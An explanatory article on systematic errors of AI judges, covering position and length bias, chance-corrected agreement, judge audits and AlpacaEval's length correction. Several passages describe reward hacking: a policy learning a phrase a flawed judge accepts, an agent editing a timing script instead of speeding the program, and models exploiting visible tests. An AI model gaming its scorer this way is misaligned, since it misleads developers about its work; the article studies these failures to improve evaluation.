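# Failure modes of AI judges: systematic errors in model-based evaluation and how graded systems exploit them

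## What an AI judge is and how it can fail

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or accepts the output of an AI system. Researchers also call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Developers use AI judges to compare systems, and they use the verdicts as rewards when training new ones. A judge's mistakes can therefore produce a wrong ranking, or teach a system to produce whatever the judge wrongly approves.

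AI judges came into use because older methods of grading suit only some kinds of output. A program can check a multiple-choice answer or run code against tests, but it cannot decide whether an explanation would help a beginner. Researchers long graded translations and summaries with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words that an output shares with a reference text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that such overlap often misses what matters in a story or a set of instructions, and that grading by human experts, who would catch it, is expensive, hard to scale and sometimes inconsistent. A language model can read any text and grade thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the MT-Bench benchmark, describes the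 main forms of this grading.

### From prompt to verdict

Suppose a pupil asks two chatbots why the Moon has phases. Chatbot A wrongly answers, in four fluent paragraphs, that the Earth's shadow covers part of the Moon. Chatbot B correctly explains in two sentences that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, and that we see a changing share of that half as the Moon circles the Earth.

To have a judge compare two answers to a pupil's question, a program combines an instruction, the question and both answers into a single prompt, with markers showing where each answer starts and ends. Zheng and colleagues instruct the model to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and ignore the order and length of the answers. The model must explain itself briefly, then print A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. The judge model extends the prompt piece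 by piece, writing the explanation first and then the letter. The program records only the letter.

In pairwise judging, the judge chooses the better of two outputs. When a judge compares a system with a fixed baseline over many questions, the system's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the system's output, so 130 wins in 200 comparisons is a win rate of 65%. Comparing every system with every other requires many more comparisons, since ten systems make 45 pairs per question and twenty make 190. Pointwise judging avoids this because the prompt contains only one answer, and the judge returns a score, say from 1 to 10, or a yes or no. But pointwise scores may miss small differences, and they tend to shift when a developer replaces the judge model.

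Scores and pairwise verdicts can also disagree. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then choose the lower-scoring one when comparing them side by side. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, add that pairwise verdicts do not always fit into one ranking, since a judge that prefers A to B and B to C may still fail to prefer A to C.

Developers can also add a reference answer or a rubric to the prompt. With a reference answer, the judge of the Moon question only has to check whether each answer agrees with it, and B does while A does not. Without one, the verdict depends on what the judge model learned about astronomy in training. A rubric is a written list of criteria. It might give one point for mentioning sunlight, one for rejecting the Earth's shadow as the cause, and one for language that a twelve-year-old could follow. This makes the judge's task more definite,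 but an answer can still earn the first point by mentioning sunlight in a sentence that explains nothing.

An AI judge is one kind of scorer, which is any procedure that assigns a result to an output. A scorer can also be a program or a mixture of a program and an AI judge. Work on training often calls a scorer a verifier when it checks for correctness. AI judges differ from reward models, which developers train on preference data, usually records of which of two answers people liked better, to give outputs numerical scores for use in training. A reward model typically returns only the number, while a prompted judge can also supply written reasoning.

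### Counting a judge's mistakes

A study can identify a judge's errors only by comparing its verdicts with other verdicts that the study takes as true, called gold labels. Gold labels may come from people, a reference answer, a program or a stronger model. For example, three teachers might each mark the same 100 answers as correct or wrong, with the majority decision on each answer used as its gold label. Gold labels can also be mistaken. If the majority was wrong about five answers, a flawless judge would agree with only 95 of the 100 labels.

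The false-positive rate is the share of wrong or bad outputs that a judge accepts. If the judge accepts 6 of the 40 wrong answers, its false-positive rate is 6/40, or 15%. If it also rejects 3 of the 60 correct answers, its false-negative rate is 3/60, or 5%. This judge agrees with the teachers on 91 of the 100 answers, which seems respectable but doesn't show how often it accepts wrong answers.

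Raw agreement misleads in another way when most answers deserve the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a teacher and a judge each accept 90 of 100 answers and agree on 84. Two raters who each accepted 90% of answers at random would both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, which is barely better than guessing. If each had accepted 50 answers instead, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

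### Random and systematic error

The same error rate can do more or less harm depending on which answers the judge gets wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. The probability of a systematic error also depends on the question and the content of the answer. For example, the judge might accept wrong answers that contain a certain keyword or come close to the right number.

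Random errors average out, in a sense that Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, state exactly. Let *r* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward from a judge with random errors is then

false-positive rate + (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate) × *r*

If a judge passes 15% of wrong answers and fails 5% of correct ones, a wrong answer scores 0.15 on average and a correct one 0.95. The errors shrink the gap between them from 1 to 0.80. If this judge compares a system that answers 60% of questions correctly with one that answers 50% correctly, their expected pass rates are 63% and 55%. Both figures are too high, but the better system still scores higher, and with enough questions, random variation in individual verdicts stops mattering.

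Suppose instead that the weaker system writes longer answers, and that the judge passes 35% of its wrong ones because they look thorough. Its expected pass rate rises to 65%, above the better system's 63%. A larger test would only make the evaluators more confident in the wrong ranking.

Several systematic errors have names. Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. Verbosity bias is a tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of quality, which would favour chatbot A in the Moon example. Self-preference, which Zheng and colleagues called self-enhancement bias, is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of models from its own family, above equally good ones.

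### How a rewarded mistake becomes a habit

AI judges are used mainly to evaluate finished systems and to supply supervision while developers build new ones. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes both uses. In evaluation, the answers are already written, so a wrong verdict affects only the reported score. An error on one answer in a hundred can move that score by at most one percentage point. In training, verdicts change the system, which then writes new answers for the same judge to grade, so the same error may start a new behaviour.

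In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, and a scorer assigns the answer a number, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded answers more probable. Training includes no example answers to copy, so the policy learns whatever the reward measures. The score that training maximises is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the quality of the answer.

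One widely used method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in that paper, and the scorer rewards each one. The training program converts the rewards into "advantages":

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread. An answer with a positive advantage scored above the group's average, and the program raises the probability of every token in it (a token is a word or part of one). It makes below-average answers less probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage measures only an answer's value relative to others for the same prompt. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises the policy for drifting far from a reference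 model, usually the model from before this stage of training. Both restrictions apply whether the answers are getting better or worse.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a hard question, and all eight are wrong. A sound judge gives each a 0, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. But suppose a flawed judge accepts any answer that opens with "Let us verify each step", and one of the eight happens to do so. That answer receives a 1 and the other seven a 0, so the group average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The accepted answer has an advantage of about +2.6, and each of the others has about −0.4. On questions that the policy cannot solve, the flaw is the only source of reward, and an accepted answer's advantage is largest when it is the only one accepted in its group.

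That push reaches every token in the answer, including the bad arithmetic and the opening phrase, but only the phrase carries over to other questions. The policy uses it slightly more often on later questions and earns a reward each time, whereas an honest attempt earns a reward only when it succeeds. Eventually all eight answers may open with the phrase. The judge then accepts all of them, the advantages return to zero, and training no longer pushes the policy to improve at mathematics. Gupta and Joshi remark that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

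A policy cannot learn to exploit random errors this way, because repeating the phrase from an accepted wrong answer does not make the next one more likely to be accepted. Egashira and colleagues point out that random error rates therefore stay constant during training, while systematic error rates can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid the errors. Suppose the judge's only error is to accept wrong answers that open with the phrase. If 1% of the policy's wrong answers open with it at the start of training, an audit at that point will report a false-positive rate of 1%. Once every wrong answer opens with it, the same judge has a false-positive rate of 100%. The onset of exploitation is the training step at which a policy measurably begins to exploit its judge. Researchers can locate it only if they also grade the answers with a more trustworthy method, because the proxy reward keeps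 rising.

### Goodhart's law and the definition of reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising, or while lowering, the quality it stands for. The idea is older than AI training. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy in 1975, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a sentence that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes in its discussion of how optimisation magnifies small errors in a stated goal. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* also explains four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018:

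- In the regressional form the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a basketball coach recruits by height alone.
- In the extremal form optimisation pushes into unusual territory where the old correlation no longer holds.
- In the causal form proxy and goal rise together for some other reason, so that forcing up the proxy does nothing for the goal.
- In the adversarial form someone manipulates the proxy on purpose.

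Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. Write *J*₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under the true reward function, and *J*₂(π) for what it can expect under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

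*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner values the second robot's work twice as much. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never reverses the order of two cleaning plans, so it is unhackable even though it is incomplete.

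Such safe omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set includes every policy, even those that choose their actions partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions values all policies equally. This suggests that looking for an AI judge with no exploitable gap is close to hopeless. But under their definition, a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if no training run would ever come across it, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition "arguably too strict".

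*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the less strict of the two definitions. This definition tests whether optimisation makes matters worse than before, which is also the practical question for a developer who trains against a judge.

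### How an error comes to be used

The same flaw in a judge can do different kinds of harm, depending on whether anything exploits it. Often nothing does. Zheng and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and preferred whichever came first. Neither chatbot could control the order or benefit from the verdict. An evaluator who suspects such a flaw can ask for the verdict twice, swapping the answers the second time, and call the result a tie if the verdicts conflict.

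Selection and training can exploit a judge's errors without any intention to cheat. A developer who samples a hundred answers and keeps the one with the highest score is in effect searching for answers the judge overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which fitted curves to how true quality departs from a reward model's score under such pressure, gives length as a possible example. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may come to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. Training takes this search further. Skalse and colleagues recall a boat in a racing game that spun in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the course, and a robot that fooled its reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Trial and reward are enough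 to produce such behaviour, even in a system with no notion of being graded. Occasional checks on the judge are a weak defence, since training samples far more answers than any auditor will read.

An agent, meaning an AI system that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line, can also reason about its scorer and act on the conclusion. For example, an agent asked to make a program run faster might find the script that times the program and edit it to report a shorter time, leaving the program as slow as before. The 2022 paper on reward-model overoptimisation set such deliberate manipulation aside, on the grounds that the models it studied were not capable enough for it, and warned that its curves might not hold for models that were. More recently, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported cases in which leading models exploited the evaluation machinery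 or visible test cases instead of doing the intended task. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites that report and cautions that such examples do not show how common the behaviour is.

The final output may not reveal whether an agent planned its exploit. An agent that special-cases the visible tests may be repeating a habit from training, or it may have worked out how the grading works. To tell which, researchers need a record of which files the agent opened, what it changed, and what it wrote about the scorer before it acted.

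## Answer order: MT-Bench and an audit of 21 judges

Position bias is the easiest of a judge's systematic errors to detect because the check needs no gold labels. An evaluator swaps the order of two answers, which doesn't affect their quality, and sees whether the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues ran this check in 2023, in the work that persuaded many developers to use AI judges in place of people. Three years later, a much larger audit covered 21 newer judges.

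### What MT-Bench measured

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and each question has a follow-up. Six chatbots answered them. GPT-4 then judged pairs of answers, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues also built Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better reply. They compared AI judges' verdicts with 3,000 of those votes.

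On the first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. The MT-Bench paper summarised this by saying that strong judges reach over 80% agreement, the same level as people. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) credits this result with popularising AI judges. Benchmark designers soon built other tests around them.

The 85% is the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen expert pick the same winner on a randomly chosen question. It excludes ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, which cuts the number of votes from 1,343 to 859. With ties kept as a third verdict, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them.

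GPT-4's higher agreement rate does not mean that it judged better than the experts. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared everyone with the majority vote. Without ties, individual experts matched the majority 90% of the time and GPT-4 85%. Agreement also varied with the gap between the chatbots, from about 70% when they were similarly strong to nearly 100% when one was far better.

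A judge can agree with people's preferences and still fail to recognise a correct answer. GPT-4 judged answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Failures fell to 3 when it first solved each problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference.

The same paper reported verbosity bias and possible self-preference. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the lists they contained, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, against 8.7% for GPT-4. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also seemed to favour their own answers, but the data were too limited to confirm this.

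### The swap test

A swap test shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders. A judge that compares content should pick the same answer both times. If it picks the same position twice, it has chosen a different answer each time. A judge may also pick a winner in one order and declare a tie in the other, which *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) counts separately. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes.

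Zheng and colleagues made the test hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs and favoured the first answer on 30%. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46.2%, and Claude-v1 on only 23.8%, with 75% of its verdicts favouring the first answer. Claude-v1 was partly favouring the name "Assistant A". When the researchers swapped the names, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it favoured the second answer more often than the first.

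The bias was much weaker when the answers clearly differed in quality. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, a far weaker model, but on only 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1. It was also more consistent on mathematics and coding (86% each) than on writing (42%) or the humanities (36%). An earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, examined 15 judges in over 150,000 evaluations and likewise found that the quality gap between two answers strongly affects position bias.

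Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 questions, always showing X's answer first. It prefers X on 30 questions and Y on 40 regardless of order, and on the other 30 it picks whichever answer comes first. X then wins 60 to 40, even though the judge prefers Y more often when order doesn't affect its choice.

The conservative repair counts every conflict as a tie, which gives 30 wins for X, 40 for Y and 30 ties. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still uses this rule for all its pairwise comparisons. The other repair averages the two passes. Each system gets half a win for every reversal, so X scores 45 and Y scores 55. The conservative repair gives the same totals if each tie counts as half a win for each system. With many questions, an evaluator can approximate the average with half as many judgments by putting each pair in a random order and judging it once.

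Both repairs remove the advantage an answer gets from its position, but they cannot recover the judgment the judge failed to make on those 30 questions. They also miss errors that don't depend on position. A judge that prefers long answers, for example, will choose the longer one in both orders and pass the test.

Zheng and colleagues tried to make the judge more consistent by adding three worked examples to its prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same. The examples also shifted GPT-3.5's bias from the first answer to the second. The researchers suspected that position bias comes from the training data or from the way these models process text from left to right, but did not test either explanation.

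### The audit of 21 judges

In March and April 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 general-purpose models as judges. The oldest dated from April 2024 and the newest, including GPT-5.4, from March 2026. The researchers collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human verdicts of A, B or tie.
- JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.
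- RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

RewardBench's standard loading program puts every chosen answer in position A, so a judge that always printed A would agree with every label. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, reveals the problem because every judge scores zero. When every label is A, a judge agrees with the labels as often as it prints A, which is also the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues randomised the positions before testing.

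They used three protocols. The agreement protocol compares one verdict per pair with the gold label. The consistency protocol, which covered 17 of the judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, repeats each judgment three to five times and also swaps the answers. The bias audit judges MT-Bench pairs in both orders and defines position bias as

position bias = |P(A wins) − 0.5|

where P(A wins) is the share of verdicts that go to the first slot across both orders. If a judge's choices depend only on content, each slot wins half the time and the bias is 0. If the judge always picks the same slot, the bias is 0.5. The same audit measured verbosity bias and found very little under its single prompt.

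Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest position bias, at 0.002, and Qwen 3 8B the highest, at 0.192. Taken literally, the definition implies that one answer position won about 69% of Qwen's decisions, but the score is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which position. Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built to reason at length would all stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. They switched off or tightly limited this reasoning to keep the judges comparable, so the results may not hold for the same models with reasoning on.

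| Judge, on MT-Bench | Position bias | Flip rate | Test-retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.958 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 0.917 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.888 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.992 |

A judge can have a low position bias and still reverse many of its verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18.1% of pairs, nearly as often as Qwen 3 8B, yet its bias was only 0.020. Reversals towards the first slot offset those towards the second in the bias figure, but the flip rate includes both.

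Comparing the two measures also reveals a problem with the bias figures. Let *f* be the share of pairs on which a judge picks the first slot in both orders, and *s* the share on which it picks the second slot in both. If there are no ties, its flip rate is *f* + *s* and its position bias is |*f* − *s*|/2, so the bias cannot exceed half the flip rate. Qwen's bias of 0.192 is about twice that limit, and nine of the 17 judges exceed theirs.

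Ties could explain this. A judge that declares a tie 20% of the time and splits its other verdicts evenly picks each slot 40% of the time, so it would have a measured bias of 0.10 without favouring either slot. The published definition does not specify how ties enter the calculation, and the two protocols used separate runs, so the exact ranking by position bias is doubtful. The evidence against Qwen is stronger, since it also had the highest flip rate on MT-Bench and reversed 36.7% of its verdicts on JudgeBench.

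### Why a judge can repeat itself and still be biased

Qwen 3 8B also had the highest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench, at 0.992, where 1 means that a judge gives identical verdicts when it sees the same prompts again. Norman and colleagues call the combination of high reliability and strong position bias the consistency-bias paradox, and they also apply the term to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

If a judge picks the better answer when the difference is obvious and the first answer when it is not, it will make the same mistakes in all five runs on the same prompts. The order of the answers causes these mistakes, and only swapping the answers changes that order.

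Norman and colleagues also ran every judge at temperature 0, which makes repetition more likely because the model chooses its most probable next token instead of sampling among several. They cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at this setting but as few as 70% at temperature 1. A high repeatability score may therefore reflect only the temperature setting. Ding (2026) argues more broadly in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that a model's agreement with itself, or with other models, can come from a shared bias or a tendency to choose the answer in a certain position.

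### How common the bias is now

Recent measurements of position bias vary widely. Soumik tested five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and called their bias negligible because it never exceeded 0.04. But his test used pairs of identical answers, so a judge could declare a tie. The 2023 judges also passed that test but showed position bias when the answers were only similar.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) compares chatbot replies containing advertisements. It used real pairs and counted judges as consistent only if they gave the same verdict, whether a win or a tie, after the replies were swapped. Its eight judges were inconsistent on 31.4% of decisions on average, and the lowest rate was 24.4%. Order can affect verdicts on long texts even more. GPT-4o-mini reversed 12.7% of its MT-Bench verdicts in the 2026 audit, but *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that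 the model chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs in one long-form dataset.

The direction of the bias varies too. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped. In 794 of these it chose whichever answer came second both times, and in only one did it choose whichever came first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on 142 comparisons, and its errors were less one-sided. An evaluator therefore can't correct for position bias by assuming that judges favour the first answer, as most did in 2023.

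Stronger judges generally reverse fewer verdicts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the flip rate fell from 32% for the small Qwen3-1.7B to between 12% and 15% for several MiniMax models. Across eight judges, higher accuracy correlated with fewer reversals, though on a single dataset. In the 2026 audit, judges usually reversed more verdicts on harder questions, and the average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions and reversed only about 2% of their JudgeBench verdicts.

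A high flip rate doesn't always make a ranking unreliable. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most inconsistency are often those that matter least for recovering people's ranking of systems. If two answers are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm. This is less reassuring for a developer comparing two versions of the same system, since most of those comparisons may be close.

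Scoring answers one at a time does not remove all order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) points out that a judge with a rubric still chooses from a list of possible scores. In tests of six judges on four datasets, the order of the scores and the order of the criteria both affected the result. The paper proposes repeating the judgment so that each score appears equally often in each position.

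### Does raw agreement overstate skill by 34 to 41 points?

Norman and colleagues also argue that raw agreement makes judges look far better than they are. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.511, a difference of 33.8 points. Across the 21 judges, the difference ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 points, which they attribute to agreement expected by chance.

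Chance alone cannot account for so large a gap. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, and the calculation gives

kappa = (0.849 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.698

That is a difference of 15.1 points, less than half the reported difference. With three equally common labels, chance agreement falls to 33% and kappa rises to about 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of about 69%, which would mean that some labels were much more common than others. Yet Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced. They also say that balance raises chance agreement, but it lowers it.

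More likely, the two figures cover different sets of comparisons. The audit defines raw agreement to exclude every comparison that people called a tie, but its discussion of kappa treats ties as a third label. If kappa includes ties and chance agreement is 33%, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%. In 2023, GPT-4's agreement showed almost the same drop when ties were included, from 85% to 66%. When Soumik kept ties as labels on a sample of 400 MT-Bench comparisons, his best configuration had similar results, with 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549.

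On this reading, about half of the 33.8 points comes from putting the ties back in and the rest from correcting for chance. RewardBench is a useful check because its labels include no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement there is 95.6%, which should give a kappa of about 0.91, and the audit reports 0.898.

If both MT-Bench figures left out ties and the two remaining labels were equally common, the gap for these judges would be 15 to 21 points. This is an inference, since the audit does not give raw agreement with ties included. Reporting kappa is still sensible, but "34 to 41 points" does not measure how much chance inflates agreement.

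A kappa near 0.5 also does not show that a judge is worse than a person. The experts in 2023 agreed with one another 63% of the time with ties included, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 if the three labels were equally common. Much of the remaining disagreement on MT-Bench may therefore arise because people differ on which answers are better and when to call a tie.

### Changing ranks and recommended checks

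A judge's rank depended heavily on the benchmark. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between two of the three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell furthest, from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all three.

Some of these changes in rank probably mean little. All 21 judges had MT-Bench kappas between 0.376 and 0.511, so neighbouring judges differed by less than 0.01 on average. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth, but its kappa was only 0.03 above that of the judge in 15th, and the audit gives no confidence intervals. Close scores don't fully explain its fall on JudgeBench, though, because scores on that benchmark vary widely. JudgeBench also tests correctness rather than preference, and a judge that predicts people's preferences well may be poor at identifying correct answers.

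Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before a developer relies on a judge:

1. Report kappa, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, alongside raw agreement.
2. Judge every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing stored responses.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
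5. If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks would flag Qwen 3 8B, but MiniMax M2.7 would pass the position test despite changing its verdict on nearly one pair in five. Developers should therefore also report the flip rate, state how they count ties, and run the test on pairs of answers as close in quality as those they intend to compare.

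## Length and style: AlpacaEval and the constant answer that won

A swap test cannot detect a preference for long answers, so an evaluator has to either vary an answer's length while keeping its content fixed or estimate statistically how much of a score comes from length. Researchers have done both. Much of this work began with AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark whose scores developers could raise just by asking a model for more detail.

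### How AlpacaEval computes a win rate

AlpacaEval contains 805 instructions that represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. The tested system and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers in random order and returns the probability that it prefers the tested system's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. If the judge returned 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions, the win rate would be 60%.

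Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested how much this number depends on length. They compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself, using its ordinary answers as the baseline, so its win rate with no change to the prompt is 50%. When they asked it to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, its win rate was 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it was 64.3%, so changing one sentence in the prompt moved the score by 41 points.

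Part of that difference may be deserved, since a detailed answer can contain more useful information. People also tend to choose longer answers, which is why AlpacaEval's designers had left length uncontrolled. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites figures from AlpacaEval's data in which people chose the longer answer 64% of the time and a GPT-4 judge chose it 68% of the time.

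Once developers used AlpacaEval as a public leaderboard, systems could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers in ways that probably would not have worked on people, according to Dubois and colleagues. Claude 2.1 normally scored 15.7%, below the 18.3% of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, but it scored 24.4% when prompted to give more detail.

### Taking length out of the score

The length-controlled version keeps the same answers and the same verdicts. It estimates what the win rate would have been if the tested system's answers had been as long as the baseline's. To do this, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for predicting a probability:

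P(system wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function converts any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers become more than 50%, and negative numbers less. The three terms are:

- **Model:** θₘ − θ_b, the general advantage of the tested system *m* over the baseline *b*.
- **Length:** φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences). The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects this system's verdicts.
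- **Instruction:** (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ, where γₓ represents the difficulty of instruction *x* for the baseline. It allows for the fact that the baseline may be much better at coding, say, than at other tasks.

The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a value of 0.76, and an answer two standard deviations longer gets 0.96. The value never exceeds 1.

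The instruction difficulties come from a joint regression over all the systems on the leaderboard. The program then fits the other coefficients for each system separately, so adding a new system doesn't change the existing systems' scores. Finally, it sets the length term to zero, computes a probability for each instruction from the two remaining terms, and averages the results.

Suppose a system has a model term of −0.5, a φ of 1 and an instruction term of zero. On a question where its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the sum is −0.5 + 0.76 = 0.26, which gives a 56% chance of winning. With the length term at zero, the sum is −0.5 and the chance falls to 38%, so under this regression the system was winning because its answers were long.

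The correction also keeps win rates easy to interpret. A baseline compared with itself still scores 50%, and swapping the two systems still turns a score of 30% into 70%. Dividing the win rate by answer length would generally not preserve these properties.

### What the correction fixed and what it left

| System | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: detailed | Controlled: concise | Controlled: standard | Controlled: detailed |
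|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the concise and detailed prompts shrank from 41 points to about 10, and for Mixtral it almost disappeared. Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points when asked for detail. The remaining gains could come from better answers or from an imperfect correction, and these win rates are not enough to tell which.

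The leaderboard changed considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places, while a fine-tuned Mistral model whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's fell eight. Open models trained on preference data had the largest losses, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with such models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

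Controlling for length also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 systems. With so few systems, the improvement narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect reference, because its voters may reward length and other surface features too.

A developer can exploit the correction too, by keeping the few answers that clearly beat the baseline at a similar length and cutting all the others to a few characters. The short answers lose, but the regression attributes those losses to length, and setting the length term to zero removes their effect from the score. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They therefore added a weak penalty on φ, so that the regression attributes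 poor results to the system before it attributes them to length. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

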